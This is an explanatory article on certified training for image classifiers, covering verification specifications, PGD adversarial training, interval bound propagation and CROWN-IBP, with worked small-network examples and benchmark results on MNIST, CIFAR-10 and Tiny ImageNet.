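# Certified training: neural network losses built from verifier bounds

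## From a requirement to a training loss and a proof

Certified training is a way of training neural networks so that a computer program can then prove that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. In the most studied case, the network classifies images, and the requirement is that small changes to an image's pixels never change the predicted label.

Certified training grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies although they hardly look different from images it classifies correctly. Testing cannot rule them out, because a single image can be changed slightly in far more ways than anyone could try. A proof could rule them out, but verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, usually run out of time on networks trained in the ordinary way. Certified training therefore puts a fast verifier inside the training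 loop and adjusts the network's weights until the proofs become easy enough to succeed.

### Networks, logits and cross-entropy

A ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine layer multiplies a vector of values by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. A convolution is an affine layer whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. Then the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), acts on each value separately. A neuron is "on" if its value before the ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is one affine function, which is easy to analyse, but the pattern changes with the input, and this makes the network difficult to analyse.

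The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier it outputs one score per class, the logit, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit. If t is the true class and z the vector of logits, the logit margin against another class j is mⱼ = zₜ − zⱼ, and the network is right when every margin is positive. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In terms of margins it is

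loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), summed over all wrong classes j.

So the loss depends only on the margins and rises whenever a margin falls. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), every term in the sum is below 1, so every margin is positive.

### The requirement as an inequality

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write a specification as a linear inequality on the outputs that must hold throughout a set X of inputs:

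cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every input in X,

where c is a vector of fixed coefficients and d a fixed number.

Take the requirement that a change of at most ε per pixel must not change the label. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, X is the box of all images whose every value lies within ε of the original's. The number ε is the perturbation radius, and the literature calls the box an ℓ∞ ball. For the output side, choose a wrong class j, give c the entry +1 for class j, −1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and set d to 0. The left-hand side becomes zⱼ − zₜ, the negative of the margin, and the inequality forbids class j from overtaking the true class anywhere in the box. Ten classes need nine such inequalities. (This version lets an exact tie through; most later papers ask for strictly positive margins.)

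Today's tools take their problems in much the same form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The problem file states the requirement by describing a counterexample, such as an image in the given box for which some other class scores highest. The tool must either show that no counterexample exists or produce one. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

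A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The requirement is y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square, which fits the format with c = 1 and d = −2.5. To find the true maximum, go through the on/off patterns:

- With both neurons on, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
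- With only h1 on, y = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
- With only h2 on, y = x1 − x2, also at most 2.
- With both off, y = 0.

The input (1, 0) gives h1 = h2 = 1 and y = 2, so the maximum is exactly 2. The requirement holds with 0.5 to spare.

Two neurons made four cases, and n neurons can make up to 2ⁿ. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues used on small colour images has about 230,000 hidden neurons. Many cases cannot occur inside a small box, which leaves fewer to check, but the general problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

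### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. A natural way to ask for robustness is to replace the loss at each image by the largest loss anywhere in its box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this problem the form that the field still uses:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with true class t, of max L(θ, x′, t) for x′ in the box around x.

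Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, and L is the loss. The inner maximisation finds the input in the box with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Solving the inner problem would give a guarantee, because a worst-case loss below log 2 means that no input in the box changes the label. But the inner problem is as hard as verification, and training would have to solve it again for every image at every update, so practical methods replace it with something easier to compute.

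One substitute is an attack. The loss at any particular input in the box is at most the maximum, so a search that ends at a bad input supplies a lower bound on the worst case. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the box if it has left:

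x′ ← project(x′ + α · sign(gradient of L at x′)).

After several repetitions, x′ is the adversarial input. Adversarial training updates the weights on x′ instead of the original image, and the loss on x′ is called the adversarial loss.

PGD can miss inputs that a network misclassifies. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues show one. For an image of a handwritten eight and a radius of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found nothing that their network misclassified, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same box that the network labels "two".

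The small network above shows how a search can stall. Suppose we use PGD to increase y. If the search starts at (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are on, the gradient points along x1, and the search reaches the edge x1 = 1, where y = 2. If it starts at (−0.8, 0.1), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so the search stays at y = 0. A few restarts fix this in two dimensions, but nobody knows how many would be enough with thousands of pixels.

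The other substitute comes from a verifier. For each wrong class, the verifier computes a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the box. A limit of this kind, which the true value can never cross, is a sound bound. Putting the lower bounds into the cross-entropy formula in place of the margins gives the verified loss. Since the loss rises as margins fall, the verified loss is at least as large as the true worst case, and the two substitutes bracket it:

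adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Suppose there are two classes, an attack gets the margin down to 1.0, and a verifier can show only that the margin stays above −0.5. The adversarial loss is then 0.31 and the verified loss 0.97. The true worst-case margin lies between −0.5 and 1.0, so neither result shows whether the image is safe. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes adversarial training as under-approximating the inner maximum and certified training as over-approximating it.

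### What training guarantees and what the proof guarantees

An incomplete verifier computes sound bounds quickly, using interval arithmetic or linear relaxation, but the bounds may be too loose to prove a true specification. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the specification or finds a violation. Most current complete verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases.

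Certified training uses both kinds of verifier. During training, an incomplete verifier bounds the margins for each image in a batch. The verified loss is computed from these bounds, and gradient descent changes the weights to reduce it. This works because the bounds are functions of the weights, and ordinary training software can compute their gradients. A complete verifier would be far too slow for this step, so it runs after the weights are final and attempts a proof for each test image, one at a time.

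The training step guarantees little by itself. A verified loss below log 2 proves that the label is constant over one training image's box, but only for the current weights, which the next update changes. A low average loss can include images with a high loss, and it proves nothing about images outside the training set. Several of the most successful losses are not upper bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, class them as unsound surrogates, meaning that they approximate the worst-case loss and may fall below it. The final guarantee still holds because its proof depends only on the finished weights. A poor training loss therefore reduces how much can be proved about the network, but cannot make a proof false.

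A successful proof guarantees that the specification holds, but only for one image, one box and one set of weights. A slightly larger change, a rotation or another test image needs its own proof. If a proof attempt fails, the specification may still be true unless the verifier has produced a counterexample.

A proof about a network may also fail to hold once the network is deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that verifiers reason about real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks whose behaviour changes in a chosen deployment environment, and the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs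 of the deployed versions. Someone has to plant such a backdoor deliberately, so it is mainly a concern with networks from an untrusted supplier. But rounding can also push a network without a backdoor across a boundary when a margin is very close to zero. The organisers of the verification contest met the same problem with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues now recompute every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and one that meets the output condition only to within 0.0001 cannot overturn another tool's proof.

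### Measuring the result

Papers on certified training mainly report standard accuracy and certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Many papers also report accuracy under attack, the share that the network still classifies correctly when a strong attack searches the box for an error. The true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, just as the true worst-case loss lies between its two bounds.

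Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for two networks that classify the colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, both evaluated at a radius of 2/255. An adversarially trained network had 88.23% standard accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under attack, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may be robust on most of the others, but this is unknown. A second network, with the same layers but a loss that includes verifier bounds, had 81.55% standard accuracy, 70.71% accuracy under attack and 64.4% certified accuracy on the same 500 images. Its standard accuracy was almost seven points lower than the first network's, but its robustness is known to within a few points.

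Most methods are compared on the same three datasets. The table's last column gives the standard accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained by training without a robustness requirement.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training / test images | Usual ε | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | objects and animals, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
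| Tiny ImageNet | varied photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The radii are hard to compare across rows. Digital images commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two steps, which is invisible. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 allows changes of nearly a third of the full range from black to white. Anybody would notice that, but the digits are simple enough that networks can still classify them.

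The usual network is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues settled on a version with five convolutional layers of 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 512 neurons and the classification layer. It has more than 10 million parameters, which is small for an image classifier but large for a network that has to be verified. Every layer except the last has batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's values to a stable mean and variance. After training, this is a fixed affine operation, so the verifier can still treat the network as a plain ReLU network. Shi and colleagues also tried two more modern residual architectures, and CNN7 roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better one.

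Papers in this field have chosen training settings by their results on the same images used for the final evaluation, which slightly inflates the reported numbers. De Palma did the same because changing the practice would have made the comparison with earlier papers unfair.

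## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so IBP is fast enough to use at every training update.

Interval arithmetic dates from the 1950s, and two groups turned it into a practical training method in 2018. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, started from abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a description of a set of inputs instead of on one input. Their method, DiffAI, makes this analysis differentiable so that gradient descent can improve its result. Of the several kinds of description it offers, the simplest is a box, with one interval per neuron. A zonotope is slower but more precise, because its slanted sides can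 record that two neurons rise and fall together. A few months later, Gowal and colleagues used only the box, but changed the loss, treated the last layer more precisely and added a training schedule. With these changes, the box gave better results than the more precise descriptions on most benchmarks.

### Passing a box through the network

Suppose every value entering an affine layer lies between known limits l and u. Gowal and colleagues rewrite the limits as a centre and a radius:

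μ = (u + l) / 2, r = (u − l) / 2.

If the layer has weight matrix W and bias vector b, its outputs have the centre and radius

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius formula gives the largest possible increase in the output. This occurs when each input moves as far as it can, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative, so the formula uses the absolute values of the weights. The calculation takes two matrix products, while working directly with l and u would take four because positive and negative weights would need different limits.

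ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output limits are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same rule works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid.

Now take the small network again, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, where x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1]. The intervals develop as follows:

- The inputs have centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).
- After the first affine layer the centre is still (0, 0) and the radius is (2, 2), so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie in [−2, 2].
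- After the ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], which is centre (1, 1) and radius (1, 1).
- The output has centre 2 and radius 2, so y lies in [0, 4].

IBP therefore proves y ≤ 4. The true maximum is 2 and the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, so the requirement holds but IBP cannot prove it.

The bounds on h1 and h2 are each exact, but adding them introduces error. For h1 to reach 2, both inputs must be 1. For h2 to reach 2, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be −1. No input meets both conditions, but interval propagation tracks only the range of each neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on the same x2.

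The first layer turns the square of inputs into a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Intervals can describe only a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the smallest such box around this diamond has twice its area. The bound of 4 comes from the box's corner (2, 2), which is outside the diamond. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) call this by its standard name, the wrapping effect, in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A 45-degree rotation widens the enclosing box by a factor of √2, and in a deep network the next layer starts from the enlarged box and can enlarge it again.

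### From intervals to a loss

At the output, the verifier needs a lower bound on each logit margin. It could take the lowest possible score of the true class and subtract the highest possible score of the wrong class, but this repeats the mistake of the example, since both scores depend on the same hidden neurons. Suppose h1 and h2 feed a two-class classifier with

true class: h1 + h2 + 1, wrong class: h1.

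When h1 and h2 are in [0, 2], the true class scores at least 1 and the wrong class at most 2. Bounding the two scores separately therefore shows only that the margin is at least −1. But h1 cancels when the scores are subtracted, so the margin is h2 + 1, which is at least 1.

Gowal and colleagues obtain the better bound by merging the last layer with the specification. If the last layer computes z = Wh + b from the hidden values h, then

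cᵀz + d = (Wᵀc)ᵀh + (cᵀb + d).

The right-hand side is a single linear function of h, and the verifier applies the interval rule to it directly, once for each wrong class.

The loss then uses what Gowal and colleagues call the worst-case logits, ẑ, which take the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. With the merged layer, the lower bounds on the margins go into the cross-entropy formula. In the two-class example, the verified loss is 1.31 with separate intervals and 0.31 with the merged layer. With more classes, usually no single image produces all the worst-case logits together, because each wrong class has its own worst corner of the box. Like loose intervals, this makes the verified loss exceed the true worst-case loss.

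The complete training loss has two terms:

L = κ · loss(z) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, which trains the network to fit the data. The second is the verified loss, which trains it to meet the specification. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

Gowal and colleagues measured how the changes affected verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. Their smallest network had a median verified error of 30.09% with DiffAI's loss, which penalises each margin separately. Merging the last layer reduced this to 26.21%, using cross-entropy instead reduced it to 25.67%, and doing both reduced it to 24.94%. On their largest network, cross-entropy alone gave 16.39%, and merging the last layer as well lowered the error by only 0.06 points. They concluded that training can adapt a large network's weights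 until even a crude bound is tight.

### What a loose bound does to the network

The small network shows what adapting can mean. Let training adjust one more weight, a > 0, so that

y = a(h1 + h2),

and suppose the data reward large outputs, so that ordinary training would increase a. The true maximum of y is 2a. The requirement y ≤ 2.5 therefore allows any a up to 1.25. The interval bound is 4a, so IBP can prove the requirement only for a up to 0.625.

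At a = 1 the network meets the requirement, but the interval bound is 4, so a loss built on that bound keeps reducing a. The bound first proves the requirement at a = 0.625, where the network's largest possible output is 1.25, half of the 2.5 allowed. Every network with a between 0.625 and 1.25 is also safe, but interval training excludes these networks because its bound can't prove that they are.

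Training could also keep the large output and change the function. The network y = a · ReLU(2·x1) has a true maximum and an interval bound of 2a, so IBP can prove it safe up to a = 1.25. But this network ignores x2, so at the input (0, 1) it outputs 0, while the original network outputs a. If the task depended on x2, this change would reduce accuracy.

Larger networks seem to help with IBP training. The radius formula adds up absolute weights, so a small weight keeps the intervals narrow and a zero weight adds no width. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their trained networks were extremely sparse compared with those of an ordinary network. They took this as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, and recommended larger networks to compensate.

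### Why the radius has to grow slowly

The bounds are loosest when training begins, because the weights are random and training has not yet narrowed the intervals. Training at the full radius from the start does not work. In Gowal and colleagues' MNIST experiments at radius 0.4, no network trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that predicts "one" for every image gets the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones.

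Shi and colleagues worked out how fast the intervals widen. Take a layer whose neurons each have n inputs. Each input contributes its own width times an absolute weight, and the preceding ReLU has cut away half of each interval on average, so from one layer to the next the average width grows by the factor

(n / 2) · (average absolute weight).

Standard initialisation draws random weights with a typical size of about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. This suits ordinary signals, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √n. Interval widths are never negative, so their sum grows like n. With the common default setting, each layer multiplies the widths by √n / 4. For the hidden fully connected layer of CNN7, where n is 32,768, this factor is 45.25. For the four convolutional layers before it, which use 3 × 3 filters, the factors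 are 6, 6, 8.5 and 8.5. The product of these five factors exceeds 100,000.

With intervals this wide, almost the only way to reduce the verified loss is to make them narrower. Switching neurons off does this very effectively, because a neuron that stays off throughout the box has the interval [0, 0] and passes no width to the next layer. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training favours such neurons. If too many switch off, little information about the image reaches the output, and a neuron that is off for every training image receives no gradient that could switch it on again. This process likely ends with the network answering "one" for every image.

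Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where all the intervals have zero width and the loss is the ordinary one. After a short period of ordinary training, they raise ε linearly to its final value while κ falls from 1 to either 0.5 or 0. The network first learns to classify, and the intervals then stay narrow enough for training to tighten them gradually. On MNIST, ordinary training takes 2,000 of the 60,000 updates and the increase in ε takes another 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the numbers are 5,000 and 50,000 out of 100,000. The final training radius is often larger than the test radius because this improves results on new images. The best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained at radii 10% above the test radius.

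Morawiecki and colleagues found that IBP needs ε to increase slowly. When they raised ε 2.5 times as fast on MNIST, IBP failed to train their small network. They also recorded the width of the intervals in the hidden layers. Although the loss is computed only from the output, these widths fell in the successful runs, but not in the failed ones. Adding the squared widths of all layers to the loss made training succeed under the faster schedule. Training could stall even under the original schedule. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, ordinary test error fell quickly to about 20%, but verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

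The ordinary loss also stabilises training. Gowal and colleagues called IBP stable after ten runs of one large MNIST network gave consistent results. Zhang, Chen, Gowal and colleagues (2019) trained a wider range of networks and reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that pure IBP frequently diverges. When they trained without the ordinary loss (κ = 0 throughout) on a short schedule, some networks did not converge.

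The final value of κ also affects the trade-off between verified error and error on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network with two final values. Ending at κ = 0.5 gave 72.68% verified error and 49.01% error on unmodified images. Ending at κ = 0 lowered verified error to 70.81% but raised error on unmodified images to 58.43%.

### The results of 2018

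On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues reached a verified error of 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 67.96%, compared with an earlier 78.22%. Their network misclassified 50.51% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and they could prove robustness for about a third of the test set. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, IBP had a higher verified error (49.98%) than a method based on Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation (46.11%).

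The 67.96% figure needs a correction. Gowal's team told Zhang and colleagues, who report it in a footnote, that the network was also trained with an adversarial loss from PGD attacks. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91%. This is still better than 78.22%, but another method had already reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius, so the advance on CIFAR-10 was much smaller than the original figure suggested. The MNIST result needs no such correction.

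IBP's advantage in speed was clear. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch of training for their small MNIST network on a single graphics processor:

| Training method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 |
| IBP | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, with seven PGD steps | 8.5 |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation, in a faster approximate version | 120 |

The relaxation method could not run on the largest network. IBP could, but it needed many epochs, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 on 32 of Google's tensor processors. A shorter run of 350 epochs with smaller batches ended at 71.70% verified error at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

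The most surprising result was that an exact solver could add little to interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues verified each trained network twice, once with interval bounds alone and once with mixed-integer programming, a complete method that gives each unstable neuron a yes-or-no variable. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time and a simpler relaxation also failed, they counted the image as an error.

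| Dataset | ε | Error on unmodified images | Verified error, intervals only | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.66% | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.66% | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On an ordinary network, interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Here they proved nearly everything that the solver could, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver certified about six percentage points more of the images. The extra PGD loss does not explain the close match at 8/255, since without it the two figures were 73.52% and 72.91%. Training had therefore changed the network so that interval bounds could prove nearly as much as the solver. Gowal and colleagues also observed this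 change in a toy network with two inputs. They sampled many points from an input box to trace the true range of the outputs and compared it with the interval box, which was far too large at first and became much tighter during training.

IBP training fits a network to interval bounds specifically. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at 0.3 and verified it with both intervals and CROWN, a linear relaxation that gives tighter bounds on most networks. The verified error was 10.68% with intervals and 65.26% with CROWN. At 0.4, the figures were 16.76% and 99.57%, so CROWN could prove almost nothing about the network.

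Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reduced the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and used a radius of 1/255. An exact solver would have been too slow, so they used interval bounds alone.

| Training method | Error on unmodified images | Error under PGD attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
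| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

IBP certified about 6% of the images, well above the 0.1% that guessing would get right, and nobody had proved this kind of robustness on ImageNet before. But the network classified only 16% of the unmodified photographs correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the IBP network, both on unmodified photographs and under attack. It resisted the attack on 30% of the images, more than the IBP network got right without any attack, but that figure is not proven.

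### Faster and steadier training

In 2021, Shi and colleagues set out to remove the need for thousands of epochs. They kept the interval bound unchanged and addressed the two problems they had found: the intervals widened at the start of training, and too many neurons were always off.

They first changed the initial weights, drawing them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π) / n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1, so the intervals start out with about the same average width in every layer.

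They also put batch normalisation after every layer except the last. It shifts the centres of a layer's intervals towards zero, which better balances the number of neurons that are on and off. Earlier papers had used it in some layers of some networks, but usually not in the hidden fully connected layer.

The last change adds two penalties to the loss while ε is rising. One applies when the average interval width in a layer exceeds the width at the input by more than a set tolerance. The other applies when always-on and always-off neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties shrink to zero as ε reaches its target, and training then continues on the verified loss alone.

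Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five runs of 160 epochs for each setting. The table gives the average verified error, computed with interval bounds alone.

| Training | Verified error |
|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 69.43% |
| IBP with batch normalisation after the convolutions only | 69.21% |
| IBP with batch normalisation after every layer except the last | 67.01% |
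| … plus the new initial weights | 67.63% |
| … plus the two penalties | 66.34% |
| … plus both | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation made the largest difference, and nearly all of it came from the hidden fully connected layer. The new initial weights helped when combined with the penalties, but not by themselves. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the weights make the outputs vary too little early on, when ε is small and the task is still close to ordinary training.

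The best single run reached a verified error of 65.03%, improving on the 2018 result without an adversarial loss. Its schedule had one epoch of ordinary training, 80 with a rising radius and 79 at the full radius. Shi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2 hours 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 45 processor-hours for the original schedule of 3,200 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, 80 epochs gave a verified error of 82.36%, compared with the best earlier result of 84.14% after 800 epochs.

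Standard accuracy remained low. The best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 51.06% of unmodified images, slightly more than the 2018 network. With ordinary training, the same kind of network misclassifies about 9%.

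## CROWN-IBP and why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore that neurons share inputs. A linear relaxation accounts for this by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs, so an input's opposite effects on two neurons can cancel out. On an ordinary network these bounds are usually much tighter than intervals, but training with them at large perturbation radii mostly produces worse networks than training with intervals.

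### Straight-line bounds on a ReLU

Take a neuron whose value z before the ReLU can lie anywhere between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and the ReLU is a linear function over the whole range. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable and its graph bends at zero. The chord that joins the two ends of the graph lies above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

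Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it.

In the small network used so far, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie in [−2, 2], so the chord is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Using it for both neurons gives

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which does not happen with interval bounds. The new bound of 3 lies between the interval bound of 4 and the true maximum of 2, but it still does not prove the requirement y ≤ 2.5. The remaining error comes from the chords. At the input (1, 0), each neuron outputs 1, but its chord has the value 1.5. If a trainable weight a multiplies the output, as in the earlier example, the linear bound proves the requirement for a up to 0.83, compared with 0.625 for the interval bound and an exact limit of 1.25.

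The relaxation's lower bound on y depends on the slope α of the lower lines. With α = 0, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact and matches the interval bound. But α = 1/2 gives only y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, and α = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2. So a linear relaxation can also be looser than intervals, as CROWN was on the IBP-trained MNIST networks described earlier.

### Wong and Kolter's loss

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built a training loss on this relaxation a year before IBP training took its standard form. Once lines replace the bent ReLUs, finding the smallest possible margin becomes a linear program, a minimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. This program has a variable for every neuron, and solving it for every image and every wrong class at every update would be far too slow.

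Wong and Kolter avoided solving the linear minimisation by using its dual, a related maximisation problem. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that this dual can be written as a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. Setting every α to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord, gives a permitted solution in a single backward pass. The resulting lower bounds on the margins go into the cross-entropy formula.

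Finding l and u for the hidden neurons takes the most computation. Wong and Kolter treated each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output and bounded it by the same method. This requires one pass through the network for every input value and another for every unstable neuron.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers misclassified 1.80% of unmodified test images and had a verified error of 5.82%. PGD attacks caused errors on 4.11%, only 1.71 percentage points below the verified error. The only comparable guarantee at the time was a verified error of 35%, for a two-layer network. But training for 100 epochs took about five hours on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter estimated was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. They considered the direct method completely infeasible for images the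 size of ImageNet's.

### Carrying the lines backward

CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), extends linear bounds to other activations, such as the sigmoid and tanh, and chooses the lower line separately for each neuron. For an unstable ReLU, it minimises the area between the upper and lower lines by setting α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Wong and Kolter's relaxation is equivalent to a special case of CROWN.

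CROWN finds a lower bound on a logit margin as follows:

- Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
- Replace each neuron by a line. If its weight is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line.
- Each line is a function of the neuron's value before the ReLU, so substitute the affine layer that produces this value. The margin now has a lower bound that is a weighted sum of neurons one layer further back.
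- Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smallest.

Because everything ends up in terms of the same inputs, their contributions can cancel across the whole depth of the network. But CROWN, like Wong and Kolter's method, needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and it gets them by running this backward procedure from each neuron. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about L·n times as long as running the network once. With thousands of neurons per layer, that is too slow to repeat at every training update.

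### CROWN-IBP

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with CROWN and needs less computation than CROWN alone. It uses interval bounds for l and u in all hidden layers, then makes a single backward pass from the output with linear bounds. The hidden ranges are looser than CROWN's, so the final bound usually is too. In the small network, both methods give y ≤ 3 because the intervals before the first ReLU are exact.

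The backward pass starts from the margins, one for each wrong class. On a ten-class dataset, it therefore takes at most about nine times as much computation as IBP, and this multiple does not grow with the number of hidden neurons.

CROWN-IBP then averages two lower bounds on each margin:

m = (1 − β) · m(intervals) + β · m(lines).

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss is still an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues started with β = 1 and reduced it to 0 while the radius grew. Training therefore relies on the linear bound at the beginning, when interval bounds are very loose, and on interval bounds once the weights have adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two bounds shrank almost to zero during training.

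The table gives the lowest verified error over three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss, on the same large network.

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

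The biggest gain was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the only setting in which Zhang and colleagues kept β = 1 throughout training instead of switching to intervals. CROWN-IBP also gave a better trade-off at 8/255, where error on unmodified images fell from roughly 55% to 45% for a verified error of 70%.

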